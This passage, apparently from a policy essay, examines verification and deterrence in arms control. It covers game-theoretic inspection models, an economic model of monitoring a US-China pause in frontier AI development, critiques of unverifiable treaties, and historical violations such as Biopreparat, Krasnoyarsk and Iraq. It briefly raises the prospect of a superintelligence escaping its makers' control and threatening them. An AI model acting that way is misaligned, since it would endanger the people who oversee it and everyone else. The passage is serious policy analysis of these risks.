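Von Stengel's formulas also show how long a few inspections can deter cheating. Suppose an inspector has three inspections to use over twelve monthly periods and announces the odds of inspection, and a country wants to violate once. If the penalty equals the gain, there is a 55 percent chance that the inspector will run out of inspections before the last month and the country will then violate. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chance is only 7 percent. The inspections last longer because the harsher penalty lets the inspector deter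 a violation in the first month with a 9 percent chance of inspection instead of 22 percent. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could avoid running out of inspections by setting their overall frequency, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number.

An announcement works only if the inspected country believes it. Once that country complies, the inspector is tempted to skip inspections that will find nothing, and a country that expects this will stop complying. Maschler's inspector therefore lets a random device, something like a roulette wheel, decide when to inspect, and the inspected country can check its odds. An inspectorate with a guaranteed budget and a duty to carry out random visits would be bound in much the same way.

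### What better detection changes

The American economist Donald Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed how better verification technology affects cheating and inspection in agreements that no outside authority enforces. He derived several "paradoxes of information", including that the better the technology is, the less often the parties will use it.

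A simpler game, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe, shows how this can come about. An individual chooses whether to break a rule, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, at a cost. An inspection catches a violation with some probability, λ. Let l be the violator's gain if the violation goes undetected, f the fine if the inspector catches it, and c the cost of an inspection. The inspector collects the fine, or suffers a loss of l if the violation succeeds. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its odds alone:

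Chance of a violation = c ÷ (λ × (l + f))

Chance of an inspection = l ÷ (λ × (l + f))

Suppose the gain is 4, the fine 6 and the cost of an inspection 2. If an inspection catches half of all violations, the individual violates 40 percent of the time and the inspector inspects 80 percent of the time. If better instruments raise the catch rate to 80 percent, violations fall to 25 percent and inspections to 50 percent, in line with Wittman's paradox.

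However, the chance that a given violation leads to a fine is 40 percent in both cases (0.8 × 0.5 in the first and 0.5 × 0.8 in the second). This equals the deterrence threshold for these payoffs, 4 ÷ (4 + 6), because the inspector inspects just often enough to keep the violator indifferent between violating and complying. When the technology improves, the inspector inspects less often.

Harsher penalties can have a similar effect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. In their own game, a larger fine does reduce violations, but only because the inspector keeps the money. So a harsher penalty, though it lowers the threshold, may not reduce cheating if governments respond by monitoring less. Fixing the amount of monitoring in advance, as Maschler's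 inspector does, prevents this.

Good monitoring can also make an individual alarm harder to interpret. O'Neill argues in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that an alarm from a reliable system deserves more trust, but that such a system probably deterred the other side from cheating, which makes a false alarm a more plausible explanation.

### A model of an AI pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the logic of deterrence to a pause in frontier AI development. Gan considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable and to continue safety research, but either can secretly keep making its AI more capable.

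The four payoffs come from a short list of assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects to share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy all of this value, is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2. This gives:

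| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so they race. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme. Both then end up in the race, so a caught cheater gets a payoff of 1.0, and the deterrence threshold is 32 percent.

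Findings arrive at random but at a steady average rate. At a rate of 0.1 a month, for example, the first finding against a cheating country comes after ten months on average, though it could come in the first week or not for years. If the rate is m findings a month and the response window is w months, the chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−m × w), where e is about 2.718. For this chance to reach 32 percent, m × w must be at least 0.383.

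At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when the follower overtakes it, so the response window is also 12 months. The minimum rate that deters cheating is therefore 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. This rate deters cheating even though the first finding would take 31 months on average, more than twice as long as the cheater needs to catch up.

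Monitoring also has a maximum, above which it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding a month, so the maximum is 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible when the minimum lies below the maximum, as it does here, but it is not guaranteed, because a country that expects the other to race still does better by racing too.

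All these inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The calculation can show how the parts of an agreement depend on each other, but it doesn't show that 0.032 findings a month would deter any actual government.

### Deterring a cheater and stopping one

At the 32 percent threshold, cheating does not pay on average, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of not being caught. When people argue about whether "moderate" detection is enough, one side is often relying on the average payoff and the other on the chance of escaping detection.

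A tax office can tolerate a moderate chance of catching each evader because it deals with many taxpayers and no single evasion will ruin it. An AI agreement may have only two parties that matter, and one successful breakout could be the catastrophe the agreement was supposed to prevent. Its drafters may therefore reasonably want to limit the chance that an attempted breakout succeeds.

Keeping a breakout's chance of success low takes far more monitoring than deterrence does. To hold it to 5 percent, e^(−m × w) must be no more than 0.05, so m must be at least ln(20) ÷ w, or about 0.25 findings a month over a 12-month window. Deterrence needs at least 0.032, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056. At the assumed price, 0.25 findings a month would cost each country about 6.7, far more than the whole value of the pause. The price would have to fall by a factor of about four and a half before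 they would buy that much. At 0.056 findings a month, a breakout that begins on the first day has a 51 percent chance of success.

Whether a moderate chance of being caught is enough depends on how well it deters cheating. Using the risks of catastrophe from the earlier worked example, if monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater but deters cheating so well that the chance of anyone trying is 5 percent, the total risk is about 12 percent. If monitoring catches 95 percent of cheaters but the chance that someone tries stays at 30 percent, because that party doesn't care about the odds, the total risk is about 15 percent. Effective deterrence therefore reduces the risk more in this example than nearly perfect detection does. If the 32 percent system fails to deter and the chance of cheating stays at 30 percent, the total risk is about 20 percent, still half that of an open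 race.

### Why the window shrinks

The 12-month window in Gan's model does not last. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. Those ideas run out as the follower catches up, so a country six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. After that, its speed depends mostly on its own research, and so on its computing power.

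The pause stops both countries' AI from becoming more capable but lets them install more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After two years of full compliance, the follower has sixteen times its original computing power, which in the model makes its own research four times as fast. The gap in capability has not changed, but a secret project could now close it in less than half the time.

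| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to limit success to 5% | Can the countries agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.52 | No |

The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long (0.383 ÷ 0.056). The window falls below this length at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be technically possible, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. A fixed deadline for detection has the same problem. Finding a project ten months after it began is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late by month 12, because the follower can then catch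 up in 8.6 months.

Gan also varies the assumptions:

| Change | Last month in which the countries can agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
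| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can afford more of it as the window closes. The calculation stops applying at month 31.8, because the modelled pause lasts 36 months and by then a cheater could no longer catch up before it ended. Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself more valuable. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause falls from 10 to 6.8 percent in Gan's illustration, and the payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This reduces the temptation to cheat and gives the countries more to spend on monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

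Limits on new chips would make the window shrink more slowly, and if computing power stopped growing, the window would not shrink at all. Better security at the leader's laboratories would lengthen the window from the start by slowing the spread of ideas. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up those ideas raises its catch-up time from 12 to about 15 months. The parties could also shorten the deadline for detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart. The pause in Plan A, Gan's test case, would last five years, so its parties would need several of these measures.

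The last row of the table shows a problem for an agreement between close rivals. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least begin the pause.

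The model favours the agreement by assuming that findings are always true and that the other country always responds to them. In the wider scenario that Gan uses for the technical side, racing is so much riskier that the leader would at first rather wait than restart, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also assumes, to the agreement's disadvantage, that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes a leader that is standing still. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final lead mattered, the breakout would not be decisive, and the follower would have much less reason to attempt one.

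### Leaders who are hard to deter

The deterrence threshold applies to a government that knows the odds and weighs them correctly. Suppose the true chance of timely detection is 40 percent, above the 32 percent threshold, but a leader's security service promises that the chance is only 20 percent. The leader will value cheating at 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 2.76, and prefer it to complying at 2.5. At the true odds, cheating is worth only 2.32, so the leader has made a mistake, but the project still has a 60 percent chance of success. Announcing the odds of inspection, as Maschler's inspector does, reduces this danger if the leader believes the announcement.

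The other parties can be wrong as well, because they must guess what a rival's leaders want. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, considers a verifier that does not know how the other side values the possible outcomes, and mentions maximising "excess deterrence" as an approach. A margin of safety is sensible, but Gan's figures leave room for only a small one. The most monitoring the countries will pay for has a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater within the first 12-month window. This deters a country that values a successful breakout at up to about 3.9, only a fifth more than the assumed 3.2. Deterring a country that valued it at 5 would require a detection probability of 62.5 percent, or about 0.08 findings a month.

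Some leaders may value winning above everything else, or believe that their country will not survive in second place. As T grows, the threshold approaches 100 percent, and it is above 98 percent when T is 100 and the other values stay the same. No affordable monitoring would deter such a leader, so the other parties would depend entirely on catching the project in time. With the most monitoring that Gan's two countries will pay for, they have a 49 percent chance of catching it in time at the start of the pause and a 32 percent chance by month 18.9.

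## The view that an agreement that misses cheaters is worse than none

Critics of arms control argue that an agreement that cannot reliably expose cheating is worse than no agreement. A country that keeps an agreement gives something up, and if its rival cheats, it may end up weaker than it would have been in an open race and may not find out until it is too late. This argument applies to some treaties much better than to others.

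### Unequal restraint

In 1987 the Heritage Foundation argued that the open and adversarial American political system forces Washington to keep its agreements. Moscow could check on the United States by following the news media, public debates and congressional hearings, but Soviet secrecy left Washington without similar sources. A president who wanted to build forbidden missiles would have needed money from Congress and silence from the press, while Soviet leaders faced no independent legislature or newspapers.

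Dodge (2026) extends the argument to a century of treaties in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. She argues that "authoritarian states do not care about compliance to the degree democracies do", and that the United States observes even the spirit of agreements that its rivals ignore. She concludes that unless the United States corrects these habits, it and its allies "would be better off without arms control".

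One of Dodge's examples is the German battleship Bismarck. Germany declared that it displaced 35,000 tons, but it actually displaced 41,700, 19 percent more. Thomas Phillips, an Admiralty planner who had helped negotiate Britain's naval treaty with Germany, said the main safeguard against such a breach was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates. It began to grasp the extent of the deception only after British forces had sunk the ship and questioned the survivors. Dodge's explanation is that governments that have staked their reputations on a treaty are slow to admit that it is failing.

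The explanation is plausible, but a closed country can also arm in secret when there is no treaty. An agreement at least gives the country's rivals a chance to demand inspectors, who would reduce the advantage of secrecy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that the United States favoured cooperative monitoring during the Cold War for this reason, and that the Soviet Union resisted it. The main naval treaties between the wars had no inspectors, and their members relied on spies and press reports. In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, because it was confident that a large excess would not.

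### False security

A treaty could also harm the countries that keep it by making them careless. As the US Senate prepared to vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, Spring (1999) warned in a Heritage paper, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, that the treaty's elaborate monitoring system would create "the illusion that no violations occur because cheaters will be caught". Spring even saw an advantage in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification system, because nobody can mistake that convention for one that catches cheaters.

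Careless countries may then cut the forces, skills and programmes that would let them recover if the treaty failed. Spring blames the 1922 naval treaty and the 1928 pact outlawing war for an American complacency that ended only when Franklin Roosevelt asked for a billion dollars for the navy, three years before Pearl Harbor. Dodge similarly complains that the United States has lost much of its skill in developing and producing nuclear warheads since it stopped testing in the 1990s, while Russia and China have kept more capable production complexes.

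However, a government can sign a treaty and keep its hedges. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced a list of safeguards to go with the test ban. Among other things, the United States would withdraw if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon that was critical to its nuclear deterrent. Spring knew of this promise but doubted that any president would keep it. American negotiators had made a similar one about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the United States had stayed in that treaty after it became, in Spring's view, dangerously vulnerable. (It did withdraw, in 2002.)

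Dodge's remedies suggest that governments can correct a false sense of security. She wants a "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind every negotiation, and wants Congress to insist that the administration spell out the consequences of violations in advance. She also wants the country to be able to conduct a full nuclear test within two years. A country could do all of this while observing a test ban, provided voters keep paying for precautions they may never need. Such precautions are more awkward under an AI agreement, because the chips that would let an honest country restart quickly would also let a cheater break out quickly.

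### The dispute over hidden nuclear tests

The test ban forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. The Senate rejected it after hurried hearings and three days of debate. According to Corden, senators worried about whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests, whether monitoring would work, and what damage undetected cheating could do.

Seismometers can record the tremor from a distant underground explosion. A cheater might muffle the tremor by setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, or time the test to coincide with blasting at a mine. Spring argued that low-yield tests were very hard to detect and that earlier administrations had therefore wanted to ban only explosions above a certain size. Spring's evidence included press reports that American intelligence could not decide whether Russia had carried out a test on September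 8, 1999. Spring did not say how large a test Russia or anyone else could hide.

Under a test ban with no lower limit on yield, some explosions will always be too small to detect, so a critic can always describe a violation that would escape detection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that decoupling was a real technique, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters could stress how hard the method was to carry out and what would happen to a country that failed.

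After the defeat, the Clinton administration commissioned a review that led to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The panel concluded that with the full monitoring network in operation, even a country using decoupling or mine blasts could not confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. A cheater would have to suppress several kinds of evidence at once, including seismic waves, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive particles.

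The panel also asked what a country could gain from tests below that size. Russia and China had enough experience to hide small tests and learn something from them, but the results would add little to the threat they already posed. Less experienced countries were much less likely to hide a test successfully. Even if they did, a small test would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design, and South Africa later built six bombs of the same general type without a test.

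For comparison, the panel considered a world with no ban. India and Pakistan could then more easily use open tests to perfect thermonuclear weapons, which are far more destructive. Other countries might follow, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons might break down. The United States would probably gain less from new tests than its rivals would, since it had already carried out more than 1,000, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. This partly counters the usual complaint that a ban restrains the United States more than its rivals.

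The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) updated the study. Its committee found no new techniques that would help a cheater, and that better seismic coverage of mining regions had made it harder to use mine blasts to disguise a test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Summary of the National Academy of Sciences 2012 Report* (2012) quotes the committee's judgement that any potential tester would have to be concerned about detection. But the committee also confirmed part of the critics' case, finding that nobody could rule out explosions with very low yields without access to the Russian and Chinese test sites. For Russia, the committee mentions yields of up to 100 kilograms of TNT, a ten-thousandth of a kiloton.

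The critics were therefore right that nobody could verify a ban on every explosion, but the Academies' panels argued better about whether this mattered. Rejecting the treaty still left the United States under unequal restraint because, as Dodge herself points out, it has continued to comply with the treaty's terms. It does so without the right to on-site inspections that the treaty would give its parties.

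### When one success is enough

The panels could tolerate a few small hidden tests because Russia and China already had arsenals that could reach the United States. A violation would be harder to tolerate if it gave the violator lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to have this effect: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." A hidden project could also lose control of its AI and cause a catastrophe for everyone.

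If a single success is decisive, a high average rate of compliance offers little protection. Suppose twenty countries could run a covert project, each independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, and monitoring catches half of the cheaters in time. The chance that at least one country cheats is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Monitoring that just meets Gan's 32 percent threshold for deterrence still leaves a country that cheats with a 68 percent chance of escaping.

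In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which quotes Aschenbrenner's remark, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and consider what this implies for an open race. For one country to gain such an advantage, its military capability would have to jump too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and its AI would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Rivals who foresaw this would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its own makers if they lost control, and a sudden jump would leave them little time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to overthrow their own government. Anyone who uses the one-success argument against a treaty must therefore also consider the race highly risky.

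Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each country gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 10p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Complying is better when p is above about 11 percent, so rough monitoring could provide enough reassurance.

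This result depends on the low value of defecting alone. If that value were 9.5 instead of 2, each country would need to be at least 67 percent sure that the other would comply. At 10 or more, nothing short of certainty would be enough. Gan's model of an AI pause resembles this last case, because a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and a mutual pause only 2.5. Gan assumes that a country advancing alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent, advancing alone would be worth less than the mutual pause, and the temptation to cheat would disappear. The dispute is therefore largely about how likely a country that advances alone would be to avoid catastrophe.

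Leaders may also race when they know the danger. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build superintelligence. Monitoring that lowered the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if some chance remained.

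### Inspection that threatens the inspected country

More thorough inspection would weaken all of these objections, but countries often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so many military secrets that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. Gan's model also has a lower and an upper limit on monitoring, but there the upper limit comes from its cost.

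In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting the violation and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the victim of cheating would know at once and would be no worse off than without a deal. In practice, the gap between the least inspection a deal needs and the most a state can accept depends on how closely inspectors must look and what secrets lie nearby. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, where the forbidden work looks much like testing conventional explosives.

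Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, which hid those programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the danger to Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

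Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The negotiators of the INF Treaty also faced the problem that inspections can reveal military secrets. Their solution at one Soviet missile factory was a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

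Because of this dilemma, an agreement that both sides will sign may have weaker monitoring than either would like. But Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse a deal whose monitoring falls below the minimum, so their theory explains why treaties are rare better than it shows that existing ones do harm. They also defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of military bases. They think critics of that gap failed to consider that perfect transparency might have been unsafe for Iran.

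Katzke and Futerman think the dilemma is manageable for AI. They use a distinction from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) between how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman consider AI in general a poor candidate for arms control on both counts, but they argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Countries could protect other secrets by keeping military AI in separate buildings. They concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far fewer chips.

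Daley is less confident, because seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how the owner connects the chips, how heavily it uses them and what they are working on. They could then learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

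Daley also expects AI to make the dilemma worse. Analysts could use it to find forbidden training runs, but also to extract secrets from innocuous compliance data, including old records that later systems could analyse again. A country that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and would demand more access, which would increase the first country's fear. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether this can work against a determined government.

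The test ban negotiators of 1963 faced a simpler version of this problem. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

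### Why a country would keep its promise

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's document on Plan A, Friedman raises an objection that would remain even if monitoring were perfect. Friedman accepts that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken an observable promise, but says it cannot determine "why either state should continue accepting the agreement" as technology, leaders and relative power change.

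Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these terms are the most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires, because he thinks China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits, and the United States has the opposite strengths. By Friedman's account, Plan A itself estimates a chance of about 48 percent that the agreement would fail or be badly weakened in its first decade.

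Plan A gives both countries a reason to comply besides the fear of being caught. It would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down. Friedman replies that such vulnerable data centres could instead tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

Monitoring can also supply part of the motive that Friedman finds missing. In a trust dilemma, a country's only reason to leave an agreement is fear that the other side is cheating, and good monitoring reduces that fear. It does much less to motivate a country that dislikes the terms, and such a country is also harder to deter. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a related point about nuclear treaties, that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how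 to enforce one.

Friedman would still have the two countries make an agreement, starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would add withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. An honest country would then have given up less if its partner cheated or walked away, but it would also have less protection while the agreement held.

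## What past treaties achieved despite violations

States have broken treaties often enough that both sides of this argument can cite examples. In four well-documented cases, a treaty stayed in force for years while a party was violating it. The violations range from a weapons programme that satellites could hardly have revealed to a radar too big to hide. These cases show how long the cheating lasted and what the cheater gained, but not what would have happened without the treaty. Statisticians have tried to estimate that by comparing many countries and agreements.

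### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the work it banned. From about 1973 they built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, by some estimates as many as 60,000, and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

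Other governments suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme within a few years. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme, which had been running for about fifteen years. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

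The convention has the worst compliance record of the four cases, but its effectiveness is harder to judge. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, so the convention did not cause the American restraint that the Soviet Union exploited. Without the convention, the Soviet programme would probably have been at least as large, and other governments might have felt freer to start their own. More than 180 countries have joined, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. Even *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), from the same institute as Dodge's critique, cites the convention as an agreement that may be worth having for the norm it sets, although some parties will inevitably violate it.

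That is a modest achievement compared with a secret Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The lack of inspections may also have made the cheating worse. Some former participants in the programme have said they believed the United States was secretly doing the same work, and the convention gave them no way to learn that it was not.

### A radar too large to hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. American negotiators wanted both countries to remain vulnerable to retaliation, so that neither would have a reason to strike first. Neither side could defend its whole territory or lay the basis for doing so, and from 1974 each could have up to 100 interceptor launchers at a single site.

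A country could have made interceptors in secret and deployed them fairly quickly. But a national defence would also need huge radars to track incoming warheads, and these took five to seven years to build in full view of satellites. The drafters therefore restricted the radars as well, allowing each party to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. Mayhew and colleagues note that the two sides relied entirely on national technical means to check this. American negotiators had also asked for advance notice of other large radars, but the Soviet Union refused.

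The Soviet Union then built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was about 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. According to Koch and colleagues, construction probably began in 1981 or 1982, and American intelligence found the site in July 1983. Analysts had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia, so even a building this large could go unnoticed for some time.

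Soviet officials said for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, which even critics of the Reagan administration did not believe. Former officials later said that a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been very expensive to build on because of the permafrost. They knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty, but expected the Americans to notice and treat it as a technicality.

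This case shows why a high chance of detection may not deter cheating. The Soviet government expected to be caught, but it also expected to end up no worse off than if it had complied. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports one possible source of that confidence. The Soviet Union had already put similar radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably too far in to count as the edge of its territory, and the United States had not reacted. This gives some support to the legalistic school, which saw small violations as tests.

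American agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how much it mattered. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet early warning. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing a national missile defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it was poorly suited to that. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called it a "clear violation". It never went into operation. By early 1993 workers had reduced the taller building from nineteen storeys to five.

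Neither country built a national missile defence while the treaty was in force, so its central bargain held. But the United States might not have built one even without the treaty. Congress voted to close the only American site the day after it became fully operational in 1975. Some American supporters had also hoped that limits on defences would slow the build-up of offensive missiles. Koch and colleagues find little sign that they did. They cite William Odom, a historian of the Soviet military, who concluded that Soviet leaders welcomed the treaty because it let them concentrate on offensive missiles. Those American supporters would have been just as disappointed if there had been no violation.

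### Iraq and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. All other parties must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. Its safeguards agreement covered undeclared material too, but in practice inspectors checked the material at the sites Iraq had declared.

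After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a technique from the Manhattan Project that most other countries had abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they did not routinely inspect. Mayhew and colleagues recall that an American government report had warned in 1946 that inspection "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy" would not be an adequate safeguard.

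By 1991 the programme had employed thousands of people for most of a decade but had enriched far too little uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders also ordered a crash effort to make one weapon from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They hoped to finish before the other parties could stop them. The war that began in January 1991 ended the attempt.

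The outside world discovered the programme because Iraq lost that war. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and defectors and foreign intelligence helped them. The inspectors also learned where Iraq had bought its equipment. Chayes and Chayes point out that some suppliers were in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had both the will and the means to control such exports.

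In the early 1990s, the IAEA's member states confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites, and the agency began to use more intelligence from governments. In 1997 they approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare many more activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that may reveal microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline it.

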